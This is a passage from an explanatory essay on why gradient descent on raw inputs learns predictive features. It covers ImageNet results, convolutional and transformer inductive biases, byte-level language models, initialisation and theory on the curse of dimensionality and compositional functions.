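# Why gradient descent on raw data learns predictive models without hand-designed features

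## What is learning from raw data, and what is there to explain?

Machine learning means building a predictor from examples instead of from rules that a person writes. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with the desired answer, such as the word "leopard". Raw data are inputs as a sensor or keyboard delivers them, for example the brightness values of pixels, the samples of a sound wave, or a string of characters. A feature is a quantity that is computed from the raw input and used by a later step to make a prediction.

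For decades people designed the features, and the machine learned only the last step. Since about 2012 the usual practice has been end-to-end training, which fits every stage from raw input to prediction together. It uses gradient descent, a method that can be stated in one line. Gradient descent now produces better predictors of images, sound and text than systems built on designed features, although there were several credible theoretical reasons to expect it to fail.

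### Designed features and the 2012 result

The review *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the older approach, in which an engineer who knew the domain wrote a feature extractor to turn the raw input into a list of numbers, and a classifier learned to sort those lists into categories. In vision, a common extractor was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which summarises the directions of brightness change around distinctive points of an image. Another was HOG (histograms of oriented gradients), which counts edge directions in a grid of small cells. Speech systems used MFCCs (mel-frequency cepstral coefficients), a few numbers that describe the spectrum of each brief slice of sound on a scale matched to human hearing. The classifier was often linear, meaning that it multiplied each feature by a learned number, added the products and compared the total with a threshold.

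A linear classifier divides its input space in two with a flat boundary, which makes it nearly useless on raw pixels. LeCun and his co-authors give the example of the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses may have very different pixels, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may have nearly identical pixels. Good features have to discard pose and lighting but keep the small differences between the two animals.

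Most computer-vision researchers thought that only careful human design could supply such features. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reported the result that changed their minds. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, the three recall that the leading vision conference had once rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system.

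The test was the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs and had to sort new ones into 1,000 categories. Each program could name five categories per image, because a photograph labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple. A program's top-5 error is the share of test images whose correct label is not among its five. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the contest's official report, calls 2012 a turning point, and the winners' scores support this. The figures below are for entries that used only the training images supplied.

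| Year | Winning team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | SIFT and a second designed feature, then a linear-type classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Pooled designed features, then linear classifiers | 25.8% |
| 2012 | SuperVision | Neural networks trained on raw pixels | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Neural networks trained on raw pixels | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | A deeper neural network trained on raw pixels | 6.7% |

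For SuperVision, their entry, Krizhevsky and his colleagues resized and cropped each image, subtracted the average value of each pixel, and did no other preprocessing. Averaging five networks gave an error rate of 16.4%, while a single network had 18.2%. The runner-up, which pooled designed features into long vectors, had 26.2%. The 15.3% often quoted for SuperVision comes from a version that also used a further collection of about 15 million images, so the fair comparison is 16.4% against 26.2%.

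The contest compared whole systems, so it was not a controlled experiment on features. SuperVision also used a different classifier from its rivals and ran on fast graphics processors. Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the earlier disappointments with neural networks to too little labelled data and far too little computation. The result did establish that a system could win without hand-designed features. A year later, the vast majority of entrants had switched to the same kind of network.

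Speech recognition changed more gradually. The deep networks that set records in 2009 still learned their features from coefficients that a hand-designed procedure had extracted from the sound wave.

### How training works

A neural network is a chain of simple steps called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes the weights. A common choice of nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, z), which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Without the nonlinear function, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. Each SuperVision network had 60 million weights in eight layers, and it took in 150,528 numbers per image and produced 1,000 probabilities.

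The loss is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. For SuperVision, it was the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. The contest's own score would not have worked, because training needs a quantity that responds to tiny changes in the weights, and a tiny change in one weight usually doesn't change the number of mistakes. The loss over all possible settings of the weights forms a surface called the loss landscape.

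The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its slope and repeats:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over 1.2 million images for every step would be slow, so people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates it from a small random batch. SuperVision was trained on batches of 128 images for roughly 90 passes through the data, or about 840,000 steps over five or six days. The team also used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Almost all optimisers in use today are variants of SGD (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026, *Statistical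 Properties of Training & Generalization*).

Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output. It uses the slope of the loss with respect to a layer's output to calculate the slopes with respect to that layer's weights and the previous layer's output. Several groups discovered it independently during the 1970s and 1980s.

Training error is the error on the examples used for fitting, and test error is the error on examples held back from fitting. The theoretical counterpart of test error is the population risk, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], the average loss ℓ of a predictor f over fresh draws of an input x and its answer y. Gradient descent can use only the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the n training examples. A predictor generalises if it is accurate on new data from the same source.

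### A network with two weights

A very small case shows most of this machinery at work. Take the network f(x) = a·b·x, with one number as input and two weights. The first layer multiplies x by b, the second multiplies the result by a, and there is no nonlinear function. Let the target be f(x) = x. The squared error on one input is ½(abx − x)², and averaging over inputs whose mean square is 1 gives the loss

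L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

The slope of the loss with respect to a is (ab − 1)b, and the slope with respect to b is (ab − 1)a. If training starts at a = 1 and b = 0.5, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The slopes are −0.25 for a and −0.5 for b, so gradient descent increases both weights, b by twice as much as a. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step gives a = 1.025 and b = 0.55, which raises the product to about 0.564 and lowers the loss to about 0.095. Further steps move the product closer to 1.

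Backpropagation gives the same slopes. For the input x = 1, the first layer outputs 0.5 and the second layer also outputs 0.5, so the error relative to the target is −0.5. The slope for a is this error times the second layer's input, or −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. To get the slope for b, backpropagation passes the error back through the second layer by multiplying it by a, which leaves it at −0.5, and then multiplies by x to get −0.5.

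The loss is 0 when the weights are (1, 1) and when they are (−1, −1), because their product is 1 in both cases. At the midpoint, (0, 0), the product is 0 and the loss is ½. A straight line between two points on a convex surface never passes below the surface. The line between these two solutions stays at height 0, which is below the surface's height of ½ at the midpoint, so the surface is non-convex.

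This matters because convexity guarantees that gradient descent, with suitable steps, ends at the lowest value. Any flat point on a convex surface is a lowest point. This surface is flat at the midpoint, where both slopes are zero, but the loss there is far from its minimum.

The loss is non-convex because of the layers, not the task. If we replace the product ab with a single weight c, the network can compute exactly the same functions, but the loss becomes ½(c − 1)², a parabola with one lowest point. Lavie and colleagues make the more general point that non-convexity is an inevitable consequence of composing layers.

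### Four questions that often get confused

"Why does deep learning work?" combines at least four questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) calls them approximation, optimisation, generalisation and representation. There is a different reason to be pessimistic about each.

The approximation problem is to explain why a network of practical size can represent the answer at all. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. The theorem does not give a usable number of units. The obvious construction tiles the input space with small cells, and the number of units it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs (the curse of dimensionality). Dividing the range of each of SuperVision's 150,528 inputs into ten would make 10^150,528 cells.

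The optimisation question is why training reaches a low loss. Gradient descent follows only the local slope, so on a non-convex surface it could get stuck in a poor local minimum. LeCun and colleagues write that in the late 1990s the common view was that it would.

The question of generalisation is why the trained network predicts new data. A network with enough weights can memorise its training examples, even when the labels are random, so a low training error alone is no evidence of a low test error. Picking one label out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so SuperVision's 1.2 million labels supplied about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. Overfitting was a problem, and the team countered it by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and by switching off random units during training.

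The problem of representation is to explain how useful features arise. The loss scores only the final output and has no term that rewards edge or eye detectors, so there was no obvious reason for such detectors to appear, but they did. SuperVision's first layer learned filters tuned to edges at particular orientations and others tuned to blobs of colour.

A standard piece of bookkeeping shows how the first three fit together. Write f̂ for the trained network, f* for the ideal predictor, and F for the set of functions that the network can compute with some setting of its weights. Then

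R(f̂) − R(f*) = [R(f̂) − inf R(f)] + [inf R(f) − R(f*)]

where inf R(f) is the lowest population risk that any function in F can approach. The second bracket is the approximation error. The first mixes the other two troubles, since training may stop short of the lowest training loss, and a low training loss may not carry over to new data. Features have no term of their own. One could in principle bound every quantity in the equation and still not know what the network computes on the way to its answer.

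Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A lookup table can reach zero training error, but it is no help with a photograph that is not in it. In the two-weight network, any pair of weights with ab = 1 computes the target f(x) = x exactly on all inputs, including those never used in training. This makes both approximation and generalisation trivial, so the example is useful for studying optimisation and little else. Larger theoretical models call for the same caution, because their proofs often depend on making three of the questions easy.

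### Two meanings of "smooth"

Arguments about approximation and arguments about optimisation both lean on smoothness, but they mean different things by it.

A function to be learned is smooth if nearby inputs have nearby outputs. One way to define this precisely is to require |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ ρ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, with a constant ρ that is not too large. This condition on the task determines how much we can infer from an example about the inputs around it. On raw pixels that may be very little, because two images a small distance apart can have different correct answers, as with the Samoyed and the wolf.

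A loss surface is smooth if its gradient changes slowly as the weights change: ‖∇L(w) − ∇L(w′)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖ for some modest β. The smaller β is, the farther one can safely move the weights before recomputing the gradient.

Neither kind of smoothness implies the other. In the two-weight network, the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both compute f(x) = x, which is smooth in x. But raising b by 0.01 changes the product to 1.01 at the first point, for a loss of 0.00005, and to 1.1 at the second, for a loss of 0.005, a hundred times as much. Conversely, if g is a jagged function and the one-weight model f(x) = c·g(x) is fitted to the target g, the loss is a parabola in c, even though the model is jagged in x.

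## How much hand design is left?

SuperVision took in raw pixels, but its designers still supplied some knowledge themselves. They built the network from convolutional layers, which embody assumptions about images. They also trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, because they knew that neither change affects which object a photograph shows.

People can put knowledge about a task into the architecture and the data as well as the features. The architecture, which is the pattern of connections between units, makes some functions easy to express and rules others out. People put knowledge into the data when they cut text into word-like pieces before training or add altered copies of the examples (data augmentation). Researchers call such built-in assumptions inductive biases. Other choices, such as the size of the initial random weights, have nothing to do with images or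 text and only make gradient descent work.

### What convolution assumes

In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own weight for every input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, give a tiny example, an image of 2 × 3 pixels and a filter of 2 × 2. The filter fits in two positions, which correspond to two units. With the six pixels written out row by row, the weights of these units are

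(f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄, 0)

(0, f₁, f₂, 0, f₃, f₄)

The zeros encode the assumption of locality, so each unit takes input only from pixels that are close together. The repeated entries encode weight sharing, the assumption that a pattern matters in the same way wherever it appears. Two fully connected units would have 12 free weights here. The zeros reduce that to 8, and sharing reduces it to 4. On SuperVision's inputs, one fully connected unit needs 150,528 weights, while a filter covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours needs 363, however many positions it is applied to.

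These are claims about images. If someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph in the same way, a convolutional network would do much worse, but a fully connected network would learn exactly as well as before, because its design doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours.

Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated how much each of these two assumptions reduces the number of training examples needed in a simplified setting. A convolutional "teacher" network labels random inputs that have P positions with D numbers at each. Two "student" networks learn to imitate it, one with weight sharing and one with the same local connections but separate weights at every position. If the positions are uncorrelated, both students follow the same learning path, but the one without sharing needs exactly P times as many examples because,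 in effect, it has to learn the same filter P times. A student with a filter as wide as the teacher's needs a number of examples proportional to D, while one with a wider filter needs a number proportional to D log D, so the benefit of locality grows slowly as D increases.

Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and in this model correlation can reduce the benefit of sharing. With noisy labels and equal learning rates, the student without sharing ends with the lower error. When Mori and Weber tuned the learning rate to the length of training, the convolutional student did worse than the one without sharing in short runs but better in long ones. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, a 2025 study of artificial languages with nested structure, found that a local network without sharing matched a convolutional one on the shallowest level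 and then fell behind. It attributes the advantage of convolutional networks in the later stages of training mainly to sharing.

### Removing the assumptions

A transformer is a network that represents its input as a collection of tokens, each a list of numbers. Its self-attention layers update each token with a weighted average of information from all the others, with weights that depend on what the tokens contain. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied this design to photographs. Its vision transformer cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and converts each patch into a token. It then adds to each token a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's position. These markers start out random, so the network has to learn which patches are neighbours. After training, nearby patches had similar markers, as did patches in the same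 row or column.

This freedom meant that the network needed more data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained it on image collections of different sizes, then fine-tuned it (continued training) on ImageNet. Its accuracy, the share of test images for which its top guess was right, rose from 76.5% after pre-training on 1.3 million images to 87.1% after 303 million. ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, did better than it when pre-trained on the smallest collection. In a separate comparison, a small vision transformer did much worse than a ResNet with similar computing needs when both were trained on 9 million images, but better when they were trained on 90 million. The team concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

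Two later results complicate that conclusion. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained purely convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and reached 90.4%, about the same as the best vision transformers with comparable computing budgets. So the built-in assumptions did no harm at that scale, and the transformer's lead over older convolutional networks may have come largely from bigger training runs. The other result concerns smaller training sets. The 86-million-weight vision transformer scored 77.9% in 2020 when trained only on ImageNet. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) report 82.8% for a model of the same size trained on the same photographs, using a newer training recipe with its own augmentations. Evidently, the transformer needed so much data partly because of how people trained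 it.

A vision transformer still has some image knowledge built in, because its patches group neighbouring pixels and it applies the same weights to every patch. The patches are mostly a way to save computation, since two studies found that accuracy rose without them. Nguyen and colleagues made each pixel a token, which raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small images in 100 categories, from 83.7% with patches of 2 × 2 pixels to 86.4%. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, did the same at full ImageNet resolution, using a network whose computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square. Going from 196 patches to 50,176 single pixels raised accuracy from 82.6% to 84.6%.

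Weight sharing is harder to do without. Nguyen and colleagues also shuffled the pixels of all images in one fixed way before cutting them into patches, and accuracy fell from 82.8% to 57.6%. Shuffling destroys locality, but it also means the model applies the same weights to an unrelated set of pixels in each patch. Since the pixel-token model did well without locality, the team suspects that the loss of meaningful weight sharing caused most of the drop.

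Bachmann and colleagues removed the most hand design by using plain multilayer networks, which have neither locality nor weight sharing. A plain network may still favour some functions, perhaps simple ones, but that preference isn't specific to images. Their best network trained only on ImageNet reached 31.7% accuracy.

| Network | Assumptions about images | Largest training set | ImageNet accuracy | Source |
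|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multilayer | None | 1.3 million | 31.7% | Bachmann and colleagues |
| Plain multilayer | None | 12 million | 43.3% | Bachmann and colleagues |
| ResNet-18 | Locality, sharing | 1.3 million | 69.7% | Bachmann and colleagues |
| Vision transformer (Large) | Patches, sharing | 1.3 million | 76.5% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| Vision transformer (Large) | Patches, sharing | 14 million | 85.2% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
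| Vision transformer (Large) | Patches, sharing | 303 million | 87.1% | Dosovitskiy and colleagues |
| NFNet-F7+ (convolutional) | Locality, sharing | About 4 billion | 90.4% | Smith and colleagues |

The networks differ in size and image resolution, so small gaps between architectures mean little, but the gap between the plain networks and the rest is large. Bachmann and colleagues argue that scale can make up for missing assumptions. It did on CIFAR-10, an easier test with ten categories, where a plain network pre-trained on 12 million images scored 94.2% and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch scored 93.2%. But it didn't on ImageNet, where the plain network reached only 51.5% even when they averaged its predictions over 100 crops of each test image. That was 18 points behind a ResNet-18 that had seen about a tenth as many photographs, though at higher resolution.

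The plain networks also depended heavily on data augmentation. One trained on 12 million images without augmentation scored 69.9% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, while another trained with augmentation on only CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images reached 75.4%. Adding mirrored or shifted copies with unchanged labels puts human knowledge into the examples, and it partly replaces what convolution builds in. Bachmann and colleagues found that a plain network's ideal number of examples grows as the 0.65 power of the amount of computation and its ideal number of weights as the 0.35 power, whereas for transformers both powers are about 0.5. With ten times the computation, a plain network should therefore get about 4.5 times the data, and a transformer about 3.2 times.

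### Text without a tokeniser

Language models have an equivalent of the patch. Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits text into fragments from a fixed list, which usually has 30,000 to 300,000 entries. Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build this list, starts with the 256 possible values of a byte, the unit in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new fragment. Frequency counts determine the fragments, rather than people or gradient descent, which is why *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls today's language models "not fully end-to-end". It also reports that all the leading models still used such a tokeniser in December 2025.

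A model that reads bytes directly processes a sequence about four times as long as a model that reads fragments does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained transformers on both. The byte models predicted text better when both kinds had the same number of weights, but the fragment models did better when both used the same amount of computation. The byte models used some aids, including extra learned entries for short runs of bytes.

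*Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares two models of about 350 million weights, trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order with nearly equal amounts of computation. One used a tokeniser, and the other grouped bytes in fours regardless of content. The paper reports bits per byte, which is −log₂ of the probability that a model gives to the actual text, divided by the text's length in bytes. The byte model needed 5.2% more bits overall, 4.9% more on ordinary text and 9.3% more on computer code. This is a single pair of training runs at one model size, but it suggests that replacing the tokeniser with fixed groups makes prediction noticeably worse, though by far less than using plain networks does on images.

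Byte models can also find word-like units on their own. When Wang, Luo and their co-authors had a model copy strings of words with the spaces removed, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. They then made 7 of its 28 layers work on averages over short spans of text, without retraining, and test scores barely changed. Hwang and Wang (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, describe a network that learns where to cut the text during ordinary training. It matched a tokenised transformer twice its size. On DNA, which has no words to guide a tokeniser, it was nearly four times as data-efficient as the models they compared it with.

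The largest byte models are weaker evidence because they began as tokenised models. Minixhofer and colleagues converted Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, using less than 1% of a typical training budget. The converted model scored 65.5% on multiple-choice science questions, against 66.3% for the original, and 48.9% on mathematics, against 55.3%. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a similar conversion at 27 billion weights, in which the converted model kept most of the original's ability but ran more slowly. These conversions show that a large network can run on bytes, but not how much training it would need to learn everything from bytes from the start.

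### Keeping signals in range

Other design choices concern only the training process. Suppose each layer of a 100-layer network multiplies the typical size of the numbers passing through it by 0.9. The signal then shrinks to 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000027 of its original size. If each layer multiplies by 1.1 instead, the signal grows by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,800. Backpropagation sends slopes through the same layers in reverse, so they shrink or grow in much the same way, and the early layers receive either almost no correction or an enormous one.

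The initial random weights determine this factor. Take a unit with m inputs and independent random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The mean square of its sum is m·s² times the mean square of the inputs. A rectified linear unit replaces the negative half of these sums with zero, which halves the mean square, so each layer changes the size of the signal by a factor of

s·√(m/2)

The factor is 1 when s = √(2/m), which is about 0.045 for layers with 1,000 inputs. It is 0.89 when s is 0.04 and 1.12 when s is 0.05. The network can represent the same functions with either value, but with 100 layers gradient descent would struggle to find any of them.

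Initialisation controls the factor only at the start of training. Layer normalisation controls it throughout, by shifting and rescaling each layer's outputs to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input. A residual connection adds a block's input z to its output, giving z + F(z). The slope of this sum is 1 + F′(z), and the 1 means the gradient always has a route back through the network along which it neither shrinks nor grows. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients still move.

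No single device on this list seems essential. Smith and colleagues used a family of convolutional networks that works without normalisation, and limited overly large gradients instead. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared Adam with plain SGD with momentum on two ResNets, Adam's average advantage was about half a percentage point or less. But networks still need some device of this kind. Bachmann and colleagues found that layer normalisation was the least they could add to a plain network and still train it reliably at every size.

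### The bitter lesson, and the claim that remains

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton argued that general methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Smith and colleagues say that their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", since two very different architectures reached similar performance. But they limit this to "sensibly designed" models, which they define as models that are expressive enough and pass gradients through stably. A strong reading of Sutton's argument, in which data and computing power eventually make hand design worthless, therefore takes a good deal of engineering for granted.

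*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) objects that convolution helps because its assumption about images is correct, and that an architecture with fewer assumptions needs more data and computation. The experiments on images support this. The need can be met for web photographs, which exist in billions, but much less easily in medical diagnosis or factory inspection, where labelled images are scarce and, as *X-Distill* (2026) notes, convolutional networks remain popular. No network without locality or sharing matched an ordinary convolutional network on ImageNet in these experiments. Sutton's lesson therefore holds up well as a prediction about designed features, but less well as a claim that no built-in knowledge is worth having.

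The claim to explain is therefore narrower than "learning without hand design". People still choose an architecture that reuses its weights across positions, set the scale of the initial weights, and usually supply a tokeniser or augmented examples. Given all this and enough data, gradient descent finds task-specific features that nobody specified, and they predict better than the designed ones did. The built-in knowledge is too general to explain this on its own. Locality and weight sharing apply equally to every photograph, so the network has to learn the difference between a Samoyed and a wolf from the examples.

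## Why does learning in thousands of dimensions not need impossible amounts of data?

Telling a Samoyed from a wolf means learning a function of 150,528 pixel values from about a million examples. Theorems show that if we knew only that the function was smooth, no method, including gradient descent, could be guaranteed to learn it from that many examples. Since networks do learn such functions, the functions must have some further structure, and theorists have proposed several candidates.

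### What universal approximation leaves out

The universal approximation theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of k units,

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₖσ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

where σ is the fixed nonlinear function and everything else except x is a weight. Suppose σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for every continuous function g on a closed, bounded region, and every tolerance ε > 0, some k and some weights keep |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε throughout the region.

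Zhao shows how to place the units when there is a single input. Each unit acts as a switch that outputs 0 below a breakpoint and 1 above it, and its coefficient a is the change in g since the previous breakpoint. The sum is a staircase that follows g. If g changes by at most ρ per unit of x, about ρ/ε steps are enough on the interval from 0 to 1, or ten steps for ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1. With d inputs, this becomes the tiling described earlier, with 10^d cells.

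Cleverer constructions can exploit smoothness, but there is a limit to how much they save. In 1989, DeVore, Howard and Micchelli considered all functions of d inputs with r bounded derivatives. They proved that any method that approximates every such function to within ε, with parameters that vary continuously with the function, needs a number of parameters that grows at least as fast as

ε^(−d/r)

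The number of examples needed grows in the same way. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that, with n noisy examples, no method can guarantee an average squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−2r/(2r+d)) for all functions of this kind. Setting this rate equal to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, gives n = 10^(2 + d/r). The table shows both requirements for r = 2, ignoring constant factors.

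| Number of inputs, d | Parameters needed for ε = 0.1 | Examples needed for squared error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^5 | 10^7 |
| 100 | 10^50 | 10^52 |
| 150,528 | 10^75,264 | 10^75,266 |

This curse of dimensionality arises because training examples are sparse in high-dimensional space. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance from a new input to its nearest training example takes 2^d times as many examples, so a smooth function's values at the training points reveal little about its value anywhere else. Extra smoothness reduces the number of examples needed only through the ratio d/r, where r is the number of bounded derivatives the function has. In 100 dimensions, a million examples would be enough if the function had 25 bounded derivatives.

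Both theorems are about the hardest function in a very large class, so they don't rule out learning a particular function. But they imply that the functions networks learn in practice have some special property besides smoothness.

### Data near a low-dimensional surface

Perhaps the inputs vary in fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. A well-known test collection contains 698 pictures of a sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixels. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) change between pictures. The pictures therefore lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, or manifold, in a 4,096-dimensional space. A data set's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe a position on such a surface.

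Theorems from 2009 and 2010 show that the number of examples needed to learn a well-behaved boundary between two classes grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension but doesn't depend on the number of pixels. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) draws on these theorems and estimates the intrinsic dimension of real images from the distances between neighbouring images. On a surface of dimension d, doubling the radius around a point takes in about 2^d times as many other points, so d can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the radius. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. Each range covers estimates made with different numbers of neighbours, from 3 to 20.

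To check the method, the team used a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture of a dog. When they let only 10 of the numbers vary, the estimates of intrinsic dimension settled near 10. They then trained ResNets to tell two breeds apart in generated pictures. The ResNets needed more examples when 128 of the numbers varied instead of 16, so networks do benefit from low intrinsic dimension. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made almost no difference to the number of examples needed.

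For photographs, though, the benefit is too small. With r = 2, Stone's rate requires 10^15 examples at dimension 26 and about 3 × 10^23 at dimension 43, but ImageNet has only 1.2 million. For that many examples to be enough, the target function would need roughly 7 to 11 bounded derivatives. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, consider that much smoothness unrealistic. They add that kernel methods, which fit a linear model on features fixed in advance, can also exploit low dimension and smoothness. Neither property can therefore explain why deep networks do better than kernel methods on many image tasks.

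Researchers also dispute the measurements. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1. Seven gave values between 7.9 and 15.4, and the eighth gave 84.7. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, from networks that generate images by removing noise, and argues that the neighbour-based estimates are far too low. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) describes evidence that images of different classes lie on separate surfaces with different dimensions, so there may be no single surface to measure. If the higher estimates are right, low dimension explains even less of the success on photographs.

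### Functions that one hidden layer can capture cheaply

Other proposals put the structure in the function instead of the inputs. In 1993, Andrew Barron considered functions whose rapid oscillations are weak. Fourier analysis writes a function g as a sum of waves, with strength |ĝ(ω)| at each frequency ω, and the Barron norm weights the strengths by frequency:

C = ∫ ‖ω‖ |ĝ(ω)| dω

Barron proved that, for inputs within distance 1 of the origin, some network with one hidden layer of k units has an average squared error of at most (2C)²/k. If C = 1, then 400 units are enough for an error of at most 0.01, whether each input has 10 dimensions or 100.

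The dimension does not appear in the error rate because the proof relies on sampling units instead of tiling the space. A function with finite C equals a constant plus a weighted average over infinitely many possible units. If we draw k of these units at random and average them, the squared error shrinks as 1/k, just as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people surveyed and hardly at all on the size of the country.

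However, C can itself grow with the dimension d. For the bell-shaped function e^(−‖x‖²/2), it grows only as the square root of d. But smoothness alone guarantees a finite C only if the function has more than about d/2 derivatives, or around 50 for 100 inputs. Calculating C for a task such as recognising dogs would require integrating over as many dimensions as the image has pixels, so there is little direct evidence that real tasks satisfy the condition.

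A function can also be easy to learn because it depends on only a few directions in the input space. The multi-index model writes such a function as g(x) = h(Ux), where the matrix U reduces d inputs to t weighted sums and t is much smaller than d. For instance, a disease risk might depend on two weighted sums of 1,000 blood measurements. Once a method has found U, it only has to learn h, which has t inputs. With t = 2 and r = 2, learning h takes about 1,000 examples by Stone's rate. Gradient descent can find the relevant directions when it trains some shallow networks.

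This model suits blood tests better than photographs. A dog can appear anywhere in a picture and at any size, so the pixels that matter vary between pictures, and a few fixed weighted sums are unlikely to be enough. Cagnetta and colleagues also object that a network with one hidden layer can already exploit this structure, which leaves the need for deep networks unexplained. One hidden layer is also enough for Barron's class, so that class doesn't explain the need for depth either.

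### Functions built from small pieces

The proposal that does give depth a role is that useful functions are built from simple parts. Take a function of eight inputs that first combines them in pairs, then combines the four results in pairs, then combines the last two:

f = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

A function can depend on eight inputs even if each of the pieces it is built from takes at most two. *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), a review by Tomaso Poggio and collaborators, analyses such functions. *Position* (2025), by Danhofer, D'Ascenzo, Poggio and colleagues, generalises the idea. It defines a function of d inputs as compositionally sparse if it is a composition of pieces that each depend on at most a small constant number of variables, and the number of pieces grows at most polynomially with d.

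By the central theorem, approximating a function of d inputs to accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d) weights in a network with one hidden layer, but only on the order of d·ε^(−2) in a deep network whose connections follow the structure of the function. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10^100 weights and the deep one about 10,000. The deep network needs fewer because it approximates the function in about d pieces, each with two inputs and requiring about ε^(−2) weights, so the curse of dimensionality applies to each piece separately rather than to all d inputs at once.

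Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function a computer can calculate in polynomial time is compositionally sparse, because the calculation can be rewritten as a circuit of polynomially many logic gates with a few inputs each. They conclude that all current learning problems very likely have this property. This is a strong argument that the assumption holds, since a task that no computer could perform efficiently would be a poor target for a neural network. But because nearly every task satisfies the assumption, it cannot explain why some tasks are easier to learn than others.

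They also apply the idea to convolutional networks, whose success they credit to local filters rather than to repeating the same filter across the image. The experiments on shuffled pixels described earlier suggest instead that this repetition, called weight sharing, matters more than locality.

### What depth buys: the sawtooth

A function of a single input shows why composing steps is so powerful. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. Two rectified linear units produce it exactly:

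t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½)

Feeding the output back in gives t(t(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, t(x) covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so t(t(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from ½ to 1. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so after k applications the graph has 2^k straight pieces. A deep network can compute this function with two units in each of k layers.

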